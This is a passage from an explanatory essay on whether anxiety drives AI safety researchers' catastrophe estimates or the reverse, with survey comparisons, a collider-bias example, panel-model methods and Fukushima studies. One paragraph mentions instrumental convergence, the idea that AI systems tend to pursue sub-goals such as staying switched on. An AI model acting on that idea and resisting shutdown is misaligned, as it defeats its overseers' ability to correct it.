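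Distress may also depend on how long a person has held the belief. Rodriguez recalled feeling something like a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, because she had learned something important that few people took seriously and had a chance to work on it. Therapists who treat people working on these risks told her that this reaction is common, and that some people later fall into a chronic, low-grade state of emergency. Someone in their second month in the field and someone in their fifth year could therefore report very different levels of distress, even if both gave a 40% estimate. A survey that doesn't account for how long people have been in the field would make the link between estimates and distress look weaker than it becomes with time.

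### The comparison with academia

In an online discussion of the figures, Zsolt Kelly Bene questioned whether work on catastrophic risk is unusually harmful. The same distress might come from long hours, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertain careers, though it is more flattering for people to believe that they suffer because their work is so important. Early-career academics face all of these pressures without working on catastrophic risk. Kelly Bene compared the survey with figures on PhD students and postdocs that GPT, an AI model, had found. The table gives the main figures.

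| Clearer Thinking's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|
| 68% had difficulty switching off from work | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| 60% reported imposter syndrome | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% had clinically significant anxiety symptoms in one study; 39.3% reported symptoms of an anxiety disorder in another |
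| 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% had clinically significant depressive symptoms in one study; 26.5% reported symptoms of a depressive disorder in another |
| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

The rows report different measures. Clearer Thinking's respondents picked problems from a list, and someone can tick "anxiety or worry" after a few bad weeks. A clinically significant symptom score is a stricter standard. By that kind of standard, people who work on global problems might even be better off than PhD students, since Greenberg said very few respondents reached the level of a disorder. But he gave no percentage, and the two groups may have answered different questionnaires.

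Another participant in the discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison. Academia is notorious for poor pay, too many PhDs and a lack of secure jobs, whereas AI safety is well funded. If AI safety workers are just as distressed without those pressures, something else must be distressing them, and exposure to catastrophic risk is an obvious candidate.

Kelly Bene replied that AI safety has plenty of insecure work too. AI safety organisations had an estimated 1,100 or so full-time posts in 2025, probably an undercount, while research fellowships were projected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places in 2026. Many of these fellowships last only a few months. In a dataset of 647 people who had completed such fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one. MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, followed up 18 members of one cohort five months after their extended fellowships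 ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three had jobs at established organisations and three were unemployed.

These figures weaken the reply based on funding, because a well-funded field can still offer most newcomers only three months at a time. They don't show that the people with insecure jobs are the distressed ones. Showing this would require asking the same people about both their contracts and their mood.

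Insecure work could also produce a misleading correlation, as selection did in the earlier comparison of AI safety researchers with accountants. AI safety fellows on short contracts might give higher estimates because of the arguments they have read, and be more anxious because they don't know how they will pay the rent when their contracts end. High estimates and anxiety would then be correlated even if the fellows had been no more anxious than the accountants before their fellowships.

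Researchers could address this by comparing people with similar contracts, but that can hide a real effect of belief on distress. A third participant in the discussion pointed out that believing the stakes are high leads people to make drastic career changes and work very hard, which causes stress. Suppose a software engineer raises her estimate to 40%, leaves a permanent job for a three-month fellowship and then lies awake over money. Her belief has indirectly caused her distress. If researchers compared her only with other fellows, they would attribute her distress to the fellowship and miss that her belief led her to take it.

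Clearer Thinking's own data might help, because animal welfare campaigners answered the same questions. They may work under similar conditions, with uncertain grants and colleagues who admire long hours, but their work doesn't require them to expect human extinction. If they were as distressed as the AI safety respondents, that would suggest that high catastrophe estimates add little to distress. However, the published figures pool the two groups, and with about 80 respondents in all, a comparison could detect only a large difference.

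### The survey that is missing

No published survey of AI safety researchers appears to have collected both a numerical catastrophe estimate and a validated measure of distress, such as the GAD-7, from the same people. Personality surveys of alignment researchers come fairly close, but a trait score doesn't show how someone has felt in recent weeks. Polls of leading figures in the field have covered existential risk but not mood. A critic of one such poll complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas and had given them reading that supported those ideas. A correlation between estimates and distress is hard to find if everyone in the sample gives much the same estimate.

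Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* (2026) is an anonymous survey, taking about 15 minutes, for any adult who engages with effective altruism, whether thriving or struggling. That should attract a less troubled sample than an invitation to describe one's psychological challenges. *How Are EAs Really Doing?* (Reason, Inga and Torres Latorre, 2026) asked for respondents in February and promised to publish the results, which did not seem to be out by early October 2026. The results will cover the whole movement, not just AI safety researchers, and will be relevant here only if the survey also asked for catastrophe estimates.

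Adding one numerical question to a survey like this would take each respondent perhaps half a minute. The answers would not show whether distress causes high estimates or the reverse, but they would show whether the two are correlated within the field. If selection were the full explanation, they should not be. The sample would have to be larger than Clearer Thinking's. Among 80 people, an observed correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.40, and researchers need roughly 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20.

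## Temperament and who enters AI safety

If the selection explanation is right, AI safety researchers should score higher on neuroticism than similar people outside the field. Anxiety and catastrophe estimates should also be unrelated among the researchers, but this prediction is less reliable than it seems, because the way people enter a field can create or hide a correlation within it.

### Two surveys that disagree

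The best evidence on the first prediction comes from AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024). AE Studio, a company that does some research on making AI systems reliably do what people want (alignment research), surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists who worked on other problems. It found nearly all of them through posts on two online forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Both groups scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism. They also scored higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, but by smaller margins.

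Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) suggest in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to AI safety. They don't say how large the gap in neuroticism is, so it could be small.

By contrast, a 2018 survey of the effective altruism movement found that men in the movement scored lower on neuroticism than men of the same age in the general population. About 1,500 people rated how well the descriptions "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable" fitted them. For men in their twenties and thirties, the gap was a little under 0.4 standard deviations, which would make the average man in the movement calmer than about 65% of men his age. The researchers reported no such difference for women.

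Part of the disagreement may come from the comparison groups. Men tend to score lower on neuroticism than women, and young adults tend to score higher than older ones. AE Studio's alignment researchers were mostly under 30, with almost nine men for every woman, so in a comparison with the whole population, their sex ratio would lower their average score and their age would raise it. The 2018 team also noticed that AE Studio's general-population figures seem to come from a sample of Brazilians. If Brazilians describe themselves differently from Americans or Britons, some of the gap would reflect nationality.

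The choice of comparison groups can't fully explain the difference, because AE Studio's effective altruists also scored higher on neuroticism than the 2018 respondents when the 2018 team compared the two directly. AE Studio accepted only people who spent at least five hours a week on a cause, and very committed people might be more anxious. But the 2018 team found that the roughly 250 of its own respondents who volunteered more than five hours a week were, if anything, slightly less neurotic than the rest. The team also doubted that the movement had become more anxious in six years, since its age and gender balance had hardly changed. The surveys used different personality questions, which may be the most likely reason for the difference.

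Only AE Studio's result is directly relevant to AI safety, and it depends on who chose to respond. One reader quit the questionnaire partway through because it was long and asked questions he had no interest in answering. He expected those who finished it to be junior and not very involved. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. This reasonably addresses the concern about seniority but not temperament, since people who think a lot about their own moods may be more willing to finish a long personality questionnaire.

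### Anxious before joining, or after

Even a large, well-measured gap wouldn't show that anxious people are more likely to enter AI safety. In a discussion of the 2018 results, one participant compared the movement to air-traffic control. That job seems very likely to make people anxious, but anxious people may avoid it or fail the psychological tests. Effective altruism and AI safety could also put anxious people off, for example through short grants and a high tolerance for projects that may fail. A survey of people already doing the work would combine the work's effect on anxiety with anxiety's effect on who enters.

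One of the 2018 researchers replied that he would be surprised if the movement had much effect on whether people call themselves easily upset. He was more concerned about who leaves. Suppose 40 of every 100 people who enter a field are anxious, and within three years half of the anxious entrants leave but only a fifth of the calm ones do. That leaves 20 anxious people and 48 calm ones, so a survey would find that 29% of the field is anxious. If the figure for the public were 20%, the survey would show less than half of the difference at entry. Researchers could avoid this by measuring people when they apply and comparing accepted with rejected applicants.

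An optimistic temperament may also help people rise within the field. About 18% of AE Studio's alignment respondents led an organisation or helped to lead one, and the survey found a cluster of extremely optimistic people among these leaders. The questions were about optimism in general, such as whether the person sees the glass as half full, and not about AI.

That matters for the second half of the selection explanation, in which the field raises everyone's estimate. If newcomers take their estimates from leaders, they take them from unusually optimistic people. But newcomers may be wrong about what their colleagues think. AE Studio asked the alignment researchers for their own views and then asked them to guess the community's. Most didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, within five years, but they guessed that their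 colleagues did. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives than they guessed their colleagues were. A newcomer who raises her estimate to match what she thinks her colleagues believe could therefore end up more pessimistic than they are.

### Neuroticism and estimates

Neither survey asked for a catastrophe estimate, so neither can show whether more neurotic respondents gave higher ones. AE Studio came closest, using alignment researchers' scores for personality and moral values to predict their positions on alignment questions. Its model, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), did better than chance. The most useful score for predicting who wanted to pause or drastically slow AI development was how much a researcher valued liberty.

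AE Studio also asked the researchers whether current work was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and most thought it wasn't. Because the anonymised answers are public, anyone could check whether the more neurotic researchers were more pessimistic on this question, although a person can think alignment research is behind schedule and still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

In the 2018 survey, researchers compared how strongly people favoured work on AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity's future with how strongly they favoured work on poverty and mental health. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, a few traits were weakly linked to this preference, but neuroticism was not. This counts slightly against the emotion-first explanation, because if anxiety raised people's estimates of catastrophe, anxious members should have wanted more done to prevent it. But people also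 consider where their help would make a difference, and an anxious person might decide that work on AI is hopeless and donate to a malaria charity instead.

In an informal online poll, a man asked people who think about AI risk to describe their concern about AI, their tolerance for risk and anything unusual about their personality. He suggested that people very worried about AI might tend to be anxious homebodies who distrust strangers, and that thrill-seekers might be the least worried. Three people replied, and he answered too. One respondent was about as concerned as Paul Christiano, whose estimates are far above the public's. He had played poker for a living, went climbing and scuba diving, and described himself as very low in neuroticism and very calm in emergencies. Another was similarly concerned, had started a technology company and reported nothing unusual about himself. The man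 who ran the poll was the most worried of the four. He was prone to anxiety and had previously had OCD.

Four people are too few to establish a pattern, especially when one of them had proposed it. A single poker player who is calm but worried is compatible with all three explanations.

### How selection changes a correlation

A hypothetical example shows the effect that entry into AI safety can have by itself. In a population of 100,000 people, 20% are anxious and 10% give high catastrophe estimates. Anxious people are no more likely than calm people to give high estimates. A person with one of these traits is ten times as likely to enter AI safety as someone with neither, and a person with both is a hundred times as likely.

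| Group | People | Chance of entering | Number who enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, high estimate | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Anxious, lower estimate | 18,000 | 1% | 180 |
| Calm, high estimate | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| Calm, lower estimate | 72,000 | 0.1% | 72 |

The field has 532 people. About 71% are anxious and 53% give high estimates, so both traits are far more common than in the general population. Within the field, however, the two traits are unrelated. High estimates come from 200 of the 380 anxious members and 80 of the 152 calm ones, or 53% of each group. The odds ratio, which is the odds of a high estimate among anxious people divided by the odds among calm people, is exactly 1.

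Now suppose someone surveys the whole field together with 532 members of the public. In this combined sample, 43% of the anxious respondents give high estimates, compared with 21% of the calm ones, an odds ratio of about 2.8. Anxiety has no effect on anyone's estimate in this example. The correlation appears only because half of the sample comes from a field that contains about 0.5% of the population, and a survey of all 100,000 people would show no correlation.

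The field's influence on its members strengthens the combined correlation. If reading lists and respected colleagues lead half of the anxious members and half of the calm members with lower estimates to adopt high ones, 76% of each group will give high estimates. The odds ratio inside the field stays at 1, but in the combined sample it rises to about 4.3.

This is the pattern that the selection explanation predicts, but the result inside the field depends on the assumption that someone with both traits has a 10% chance of entering. If the effects of the traits add instead of multiplying, that chance might be only 2%. Then 40 such people would enter instead of 200, and the field would have 372 members. A survey of this field would find that anxious members were less likely than calm ones to give high estimates (18% versus 53%, an odds ratio of 0.2).

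Most people need some reason to join AI safety, and either an anxious temperament or a high estimate of catastrophe can provide one. A calm person in the field is therefore quite likely to have joined because of a high estimate. An anxious person already had a reason to join, and usually came without a high estimate. Statisticians call this problem collider bias, and it can appear whenever two traits both affect who gets into a sample.

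The odds ratio inside the field equals the odds ratio in the population multiplied by a factor that depends only on the chances of entering:

factor = (chance with both × chance with neither) / (chance with anxiety only × chance with a high estimate only)

The factor is 1 if people with both traits have a 10% chance, 0.2 if they have a 2% chance, and 2 if they have a 20% chance. Suppose that anxiety raises estimates enough to make the odds ratio in the population 5, and that the factor is 0.2. The odds ratio inside the field would then be 5 × 0.2 = 1. A careful survey of AI safety researchers would find no correlation, which would seem to refute a true explanation. With a factor of 2, the same survey could find a positive correlation even if neither variable affects the other.

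A survey of researchers alone can therefore mislead in both directions. AI safety lacks such a survey, and even a well-run one would not settle the question without data on people who might have joined the field and didn't. Nobody knows the real chances of entering, but 2% seems a plausible guess. Someone who already thinks AI will probably kill everyone may not also need to be anxious to apply for a job in AI safety.

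### Pessimism about everything

Another approach is to ask whether people with high catastrophe estimates are gloomy about other things too. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, took the idea from a survey of climate experts. Experts who expected severe damage from climate change and had little faith in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering, which includes deliberately cooling the planet. Heninger expected the reverse, since people who think the current plan is failing should be more interested in alternatives. He guessed that experts first form an overall sense of how bad the situation is, which he called a general factor of doom, and then answer each specific question to match.

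To test for it, he proposed asking people many questions that bear on the danger but have little to do with each other. For climate, these might include how much 1°C of warming would weaken the Asian monsoon and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. For AI, he listed nine, including how soon AGI will arrive, how hard it is to teach an AI a set of values, and how hard it would be to enforce rules on AI research. Some pairs of answers ought to be related, though people disagree about which. Christiano, for example, seems to think that if AGI arrives early, a very sudden takeoff (the growth in AI's abilities afterwards) is less likely. It would be surprising if a person's nine answers all suggested more danger or all suggested less.

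Heninger had the impression that many people's answers are correlated, but he said he had no good evidence. He checked a few pairs of answers in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers and saw no correlation. He wasn't sure whether those researchers had several detailed models of the future or none, and they weren't AI safety researchers. He also thought the general factor of doom felt less like an emotional response than similar biases do, because people at both extremes have detailed arguments. A person could have a strong general factor of doom and still be cheerful.

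Better data came from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which about 170 people forecast threats to humanity. Roughly half were experts on those threats, and half were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events over shorter periods. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

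Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, looked at the same participants' estimates for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance that such a disaster would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%. AI has no obvious connection with asteroids, so Clancy took the difference as a sign of general pessimism or optimism. He thought it more likely that the experts were too pessimistic than that the superforecasters were too optimistic. Someone who is too pessimistic about catastrophes might well decide to study them and become an expert, but he saw no reason why excessive optimism would lead anyone to enter forecasting tournaments and do well in them. Superforecasters also find out when they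 were wrong, which experts on extinction mostly don't.

This argument is about who enters a field, but the people Clancy describes already had high estimates when they entered. If anxiety had caused those estimates, their cases would fit the emotion-first explanation.

The size of the difference also limits how much general pessimism can explain. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median concerned participant initially put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. In the tournament, the gap on asteroids and volcanoes was a factor of 14. If pessimism multiplied every estimate by 14, the median sceptic's would rise from 0.10% to 1.4%,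 still far below 25%. This comparison is rough because the two projects grouped people differently, but most of the gap in percentage points seems to come from beliefs about AI.

The factor of 14 can also be explained without emotion. Clancy points out that worry about AI and worry about engineered viruses should go together, because AI may make such viruses easier to design. Worry about AI and worry about volcanoes could both come from a broader belief that modern civilisation is fragile. A calm person who thinks one failed harvest could bring down governments and supply chains will expect more deaths from both an eruption and an AI disaster.

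People also handle very small probabilities differently. Suppose a forecaster's analysis gives a 0.01% chance of a natural catastrophe, but she allows a 1% chance that the whole analysis is mistaken, in which case she would say 10%. Her final estimate is about 0.11%, eleven times that of a colleague who did the same analysis and trusted it completely. The same caution would raise an AI estimate of 0.01% to 0.11%, so she would look more worried than her colleague about both threats. It would hardly change an AI estimate of 5%, so this habit can help explain why some people give extremely low estimates but not why others give very high ones.

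In the tournament, the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. This is some evidence against a purely emotional explanation, because a gloomy mood should make both kinds of forecast more pessimistic. It isn't decisive, since people may restrain themselves when someone will soon check their answers.

The 22 participants in the 2023 project differed much less when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the next thousand years and counted a wider set of disasters, including a collapse in human well-being. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. They disagreed mainly about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. An estimate of 30% for such disasters hardly suggests an optimistic temperament.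 The project's organisers suspected that personality played some role, but they mentioned conscientiousness, because the sceptics met more deadlines, and openness to experience, which some early readers thought might be higher in the concerned group. They didn't mention anxiety and hadn't measured it.

Clancy's view that the experts were too pessimistic has also become harder to defend on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the first 38 tournament questions with known answers. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Fast progress doesn't show that catastrophe is likely.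 But across all 38 questions, people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. If distress were distorting people's judgement generally, one might expect those with high estimates to have been less accurate.

### Entering through knowledge

People could also end up in AI safety because of what they have read. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it fairly well or better. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI (correlation −0.23). Another was scalable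 oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the participants familiar with it, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, people who come across the arguments become concerned, and some of them change careers. People in AI safety would give high estimates whatever their temperament, as in the selection explanation, but anxiety would not have drawn them there. This account would not explain the high neuroticism in AE Studio's sample, so the distress would need some other source, such as the work or the belief itself.

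The correlation of −0.23 is small, and part of it may come from mixing groups, as in the invented example. About 9% of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, these researchers rated the claim that people overstate the risks at 1.57 on average, while academics rated it 3.27. If the safety researchers were also two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.24, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among the other 91%.

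Concern could also lead people to learn about AI risk. The content writer who looked up everyone's p(doom) learned a lot about the subject because she was frightened. Field randomly assigned participants one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one a neutral news article, and their opinions hardly changed. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a modest effect. Reading a few pages is also very different from the months of reading that many people do before they start working in AI safety.

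Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part in the survey, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Field did not measure temperament, so the answers would not distinguish an anxious engineer from a curious one if both had become concerned after learning about instrumental convergence.

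## Studies that follow the same people over time

People who remember becoming frightened after reading about AI may have the order backwards. Researchers can avoid relying on memory by asking many people the same questions every month and checking whether anxious months tend to come before or after high estimates. This is called a panel study, and each round of questions is a wave.

### The two equations

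The standard way to analyse a panel is the cross-lagged panel model, which consists of two equations. With monthly waves they are:

estimate this month = constant + a × estimate last month + b × anxiety last month + chance

anxiety this month = constant + c × anxiety last month + d × estimate last month + chance

Here a and c measure how strongly each variable carries over from one month to the next, and b and d are the cross-lagged effects. If b is positive and d is zero, high anxiety predicts a later rise in the estimate, which fits the emotion-first explanation. If d is positive and b is zero, a high estimate predicts a later rise in anxiety, which fits the belief-first explanation. In a feedback loop, both are positive.

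Each equation includes the earlier value of the variable it predicts, because otherwise a difference that already existed could be mistaken for a change. Someone who was anxious last month and gives a 40% estimate this month may have given the same estimate last month, in which case there is no change for her anxiety to explain.

This precaution often isn't enough. Suppose a panel mixes AI safety researchers with accountants, and the safety researchers are usually more anxious and usually give higher estimates. People's usual anxiety correlates 0.5 with their usual estimate. These lasting differences account for 60% of the variation in each variable, and the other 40% is random monthly variation. Suppose also that neither variable affects the other. Analysts who fitted the two equations would still find that b and d were both 0.13 in standard units, and would probably report a feedback loop.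 One month's answer is an imperfect guide to a person's usual estimate. Among people who give the same estimate one month, the more anxious ones are more likely to be AI safety researchers, and therefore to give a high estimate the next month.

### Comparing people with themselves

In 2015 Hamaker and colleagues published a version of the model that deals with this problem, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It first splits each answer into parts:

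estimate this month = everyone's average this month + this person's usual difference from the average + this month's departure from her usual level

It splits anxiety in the same way, and then applies the two equations only to the departures:

estimate departure this month = a × estimate departure last month + b × anxiety departure last month + chance

anxiety departure this month = c × anxiety departure last month + d × estimate departure last month + chance

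The cross-lagged effects now describe within-person change. They show whether someone's estimate tends to rise after a month when she was more anxious than usual.

Leila, an invented AI safety researcher, usually scores 6 on the GAD-7 and gives an estimate of 20%. In January her landlord tells her to move out, and her anxiety score rises to 10. Suppose that half of any departure carries over to the next month (a and c are 0.5), that each extra point of anxiety adds 2 percentage points to the next month's estimate (b is 2), and that her estimate doesn't affect her anxiety (d is 0). If nothing else happens, her answers will be:

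| | Usual level | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety score | 6 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Catastrophe estimate | 20% | 20% | 28% | 28% |

In February, 2 of her 4 extra points of anxiety remain, and the original 4 have raised her estimate by 2 × 4 = 8 percentage points. In March, half of that increase remains, and February's 2 extra points of anxiety add another 4 percentage points, so the total increase is again 8. A survey in March alone would have found her fairly calm, with an estimate well above her usual one and no sign that anxiety had raised it.

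If a new argument had persuaded Leila first, her estimate would have risen while her anxiety score was still 6. In real data, chance would hide either pattern in any one person, so researchers calculate a, b, c and d from hundreds of people. They also need at least three waves of data, because two are too few to separate a person's usual level from a temporary departure from it.

Leila has a colleague who scores 15 and says 60% every month. In the first model, his answers help make anxiety look like a cause of high estimates. In the random-intercept model, they don't affect b or d, because they never depart from his usual level.

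A random-intercept model sets aside stable differences between people, so it can miss the effect of long-standing anxiety. If a man who has been anxious for twenty years gives an estimate of 60%, his anxiety may be the reason, and the emotion-first explanation would then be right about him. If trait anxiety raised people's estimates slowly, before the first wave, researchers would find no cross-lagged effects but a strong correlation between people's usual levels of anxiety and their usual estimates. Selection alone could produce the same results. Finding no cross-lagged effects therefore counts against the idea that changes in state anxiety move the estimate, but is little evidence either way about trait anxiety.

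### Gaps and errors

The time between survey waves has to match how quickly the effect appears and fades. If a bad week raised someone's estimate by 10 percentage points and half of the rise wore off each week, only about 0.6 of a point would be left after four weeks, so a monthly survey would miss it. Some people would be both anxious and pessimistic at the same wave, but neither variable would predict the other a month later. An effect that took two years to build up would be just as hard to see from month to month.

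Measurement error can be a bigger problem, because it can create false support for one causal direction. Anxiety questionnaires have several items, whose errors partly cancel out, but a catastrophe estimate is usually a single number. A person who says 30% one month and 40% the next may only have rounded differently.

Suppose that departures from a person's usual anxiety and usual true estimate correlate 0.5 within each month because some events affect both, that 60% of each departure carries over to the next month, and that neither variable affects the other. If researchers measure anxiety perfectly but half of the variation in reported departures in the estimate is error, they will find that anxiety has an effect of 0.12 in standard units on the estimate and that the estimate has no effect on anxiety. This would look like clear support for the emotion-first explanation. But controlling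 for last month's reported estimate only partly controls for the true one, and last month's anxiety predicts this month's estimate because it correlates with the part left uncontrolled.

Some researchers reduce this problem by asking several questions about the same belief and analysing what the answers have in common. For a catastrophe estimate, they might ask separately about extinction and permanent loss of control, or ask about more than one time period.

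### Radiation risk and distress after Fukushima

The closest parallel to a panel of AI safety researchers is the Fukushima Health Management Survey, which has sent questionnaires to people from the evacuation zone since January 2012. Respondents rated how likely they thought particular harms from radiation were, on a four-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They also answered the K6, six questions about general distress in the previous 30 days, so the survey measured belief and distress separately.

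*Psychological distress and the perception of radiation risks* (Suzuki, Yabe and colleagues, 2015) analysed 59,807 replies to the first survey. About 14.6% of these evacuees scored high enough on the K6 to count as distressed, compared with just over 4% of Japanese people in normal times. Evacuees who thought radiation was very likely to harm their future children or grandchildren had 2.17 times the odds of being distressed. The odds ratio was 1.48 for a belief in later harm such as cancer, and 1.64 for a belief in immediate harm such as dying within a month. These figures are adjusted for bereavement, lost jobs, damaged homes and a history of mental illness, so those factors can't account for the whole link. But a single survey couldn't show whether the beliefs caused the distress or the distress caused the beliefs.

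A year later the survey went out again, and 36,056 people gave complete enough answers in both years to be analyzed. *Perception of Radiation Risk as a Predictor of Mid-Term Mental Health* (Miura, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) used these answers to test whether belief in the risk leads to distress. Among people who were not distressed in 2012, those who thought any of the three harms very likely had two to three times the odds of being distressed in 2013.

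Most of this link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for symptoms of PTSD, poor health, past psychiatric illness and experiences during the disaster. They tested three beliefs separately in men and women, and only the link for women who expected immediate harm remained. None of the beliefs predicted whether people who were distressed in 2012 would recover.

The result that remained after adjustment is hard to interpret. By January 2012, ten months after the accident, most evacuees thought it very unlikely that radiation would kill them within a month. A woman who thought it very likely may already have been terrified in a way that the questions on distress missed. On the other hand, if believing in radiation harm had given some people PTSD symptoms during those ten months, adjusting for the symptoms would hide part of the belief's effect. The researchers suspected a vicious circle,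 in which the belief worsens mental health and depression makes the risk seem greater.

Another team, Suzuki, Takebayashi and colleagues (2018), used the same survey to argue for the opposite direction in *Changes in Risk Perception of the Health Effects of Radiation*. They followed people who had answered in three successive years and sorted them into two groups, those whose perception of risk was high throughout and those whose perception was low throughout. For later harm such as cancer, 41% were in the high group. People with a strong traumatic reaction in the first survey had about twice the odds of being in the high group, and for reactions in the second and third surveys the odds ratio was just under 1.9.

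The researchers concluded that traumatic reactions influence the perception of risk and that the reverse doesn't seem to be true, which is a firmer conclusion than their data can support. They assigned people to the high or low group using answers from all three years, including the first, so even the earliest measure of trauma didn't come before the belief it was supposed to predict. Someone who was traumatised and convinced of the danger in January 2012, for whatever reason, and didn't change would count as evidence that trauma drives belief. The researchers' case against belief affecting trauma relied on earlier studies that had found no effect, although Miura's team had just found one in women.

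There was also little change to explain. On the four-point scale, the high group's average for later harm fell only from 3.36 to 3.15 over the three surveys, and the low group's from 1.84 to 1.67. When beliefs settle within ten months of an event and then hardly change, annual surveys start too late to measure what formed them.

The physical danger is another possible common cause. People exposed to more radiation might reasonably have thought harm more likely, and might also have been more distressed. Miura, Nagao and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Associations Between External Radiation Doses and the Risk of Psychological Distress*, using estimates of each person's dose over the first four months made from records of where people had been and maps of radiation levels.

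Distress hardly varied with dose. It affected 15.1% of people in the lowest of three dose groups, 14.0% in the middle and 15.0% in the highest. After adjustment for factors including perceived risk, the highest group's odds of distress were 0.98 times those of the lowest. Adjusting for perceived risk could have hidden an effect that worked by changing people's beliefs, but the odds ratio was only 1.08 after adjustment for age and sex alone. Beliefs hardly varied with dose either, and about 60% of each group thought harm to future generations was likely. The researchers had to fill in missing doses statistically for 43% of people, but the error would have to be large for dose to be the hidden cause of both belief and distress.

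*Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima*, a research review, identified living near the damaged plant as a risk factor for poor mental health in all three disasters. Living nearby is different from receiving a high dose of radiation, and people who lived close by were also more likely to hear an explosion or lose their homes.

### Whether later work settled the direction

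In their 2017 review, Takebayashi and colleagues called the direction of causation unclear and suggested that repeated data like the Health Management Survey's might settle it. The 2018 study used such data but modelled only one direction, and the later studies described here didn't settle the question either.

In *Relationships between radiation risk perception and health anxiety*, Kashiwazaki, Takebayashi and Murakami (2020) surveyed 832 people in Fukushima and Tokyo once, seven years after the accident. They measured health anxiety, a general tendency to worry about illness, and perceived radiation risk to future generations. In their model, health anxiety had a direct effect on distress of 0.37, compared with only 0.07 for perceived radiation risk. Much of the apparent link between belief and distress may come from people who worry about their health in general. However, the researchers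 assumed the direction of every effect in the model, and the figures would have been much the same if distress had caused the health anxiety.

*Worry about Radiation and Its Risk Factors* (Fukasawa, Umeda and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,825 residents from outside the restricted areas, surveying them up to five times between five and ten years after the 2011 Fukushima accident. People who remembered feeling extreme fear just after the accident were still more worried about radiation than others a decade later, although the gap had narrowed. But they reported that fear five years afterward, and those still worried in 2016 may have remembered it as stronger than it was. Another limitation is that the outcome was worry, which mixes belief with feeling.

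Takebayashi's team also described a small randomised trial in which a programme designed to lift depressed mood improved participants' mental health but did not change their anxiety about radiation. The emotion-first explanation predicts that this anxiety would have fallen too. The reviewers warned that the trial may have been too small to detect a change. It also measured anxiety about radiation rather than how likely people thought harm was.

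Unlike AI development, the Fukushima accident was a single event, and fear of radiation mostly faded afterwards, which affects all of these studies. In *Those Who Have Continuing Radiation Anxiety Show High Psychological Distress*, Orui, Nakayama and colleagues (2021) asked residents in 2020 to compare their current fear with the fear they remembered from the time of the accident. Strong anxiety had subsided in 159 people and newly appeared in only 6. An AI safety researcher's estimate may keep rising for years as new systems appear, which would give a panel study more change to analyse.

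### Conspiracy beliefs

The best-designed panel study here concerns belief in conspiracy theories rather than AI catastrophe. In *Do stress, depression, and anxiety lead to beliefs in conspiracy theories?*, Fox, Williams and Hill surveyed 970 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in seven monthly waves, starting in October 2022. Participants rated their agreement with 11 conspiracy theories, such as that governments add fluoride to water to make people easier to control, and completed questionnaires on anxiety (the GAD-7), depression and stress. The team registered its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and for most tests it used a random-intercept model that allowed for measurement error. Only 18% of participants were missing by the last wave.

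Other studies had already shown that anxious people believe slightly more conspiracy theories, with an average correlation of 0.19 in one review of 17 studies. The panel study tested whether changes in distress lead to changes in belief, or the reverse. Only one of its 15 hypotheses was supported: people's belief in conspiracy theories rose very slightly after a month in which they were more anxious than usual (an effect of 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.05). Belief had no detectable effect on anxiety, depression or stress.

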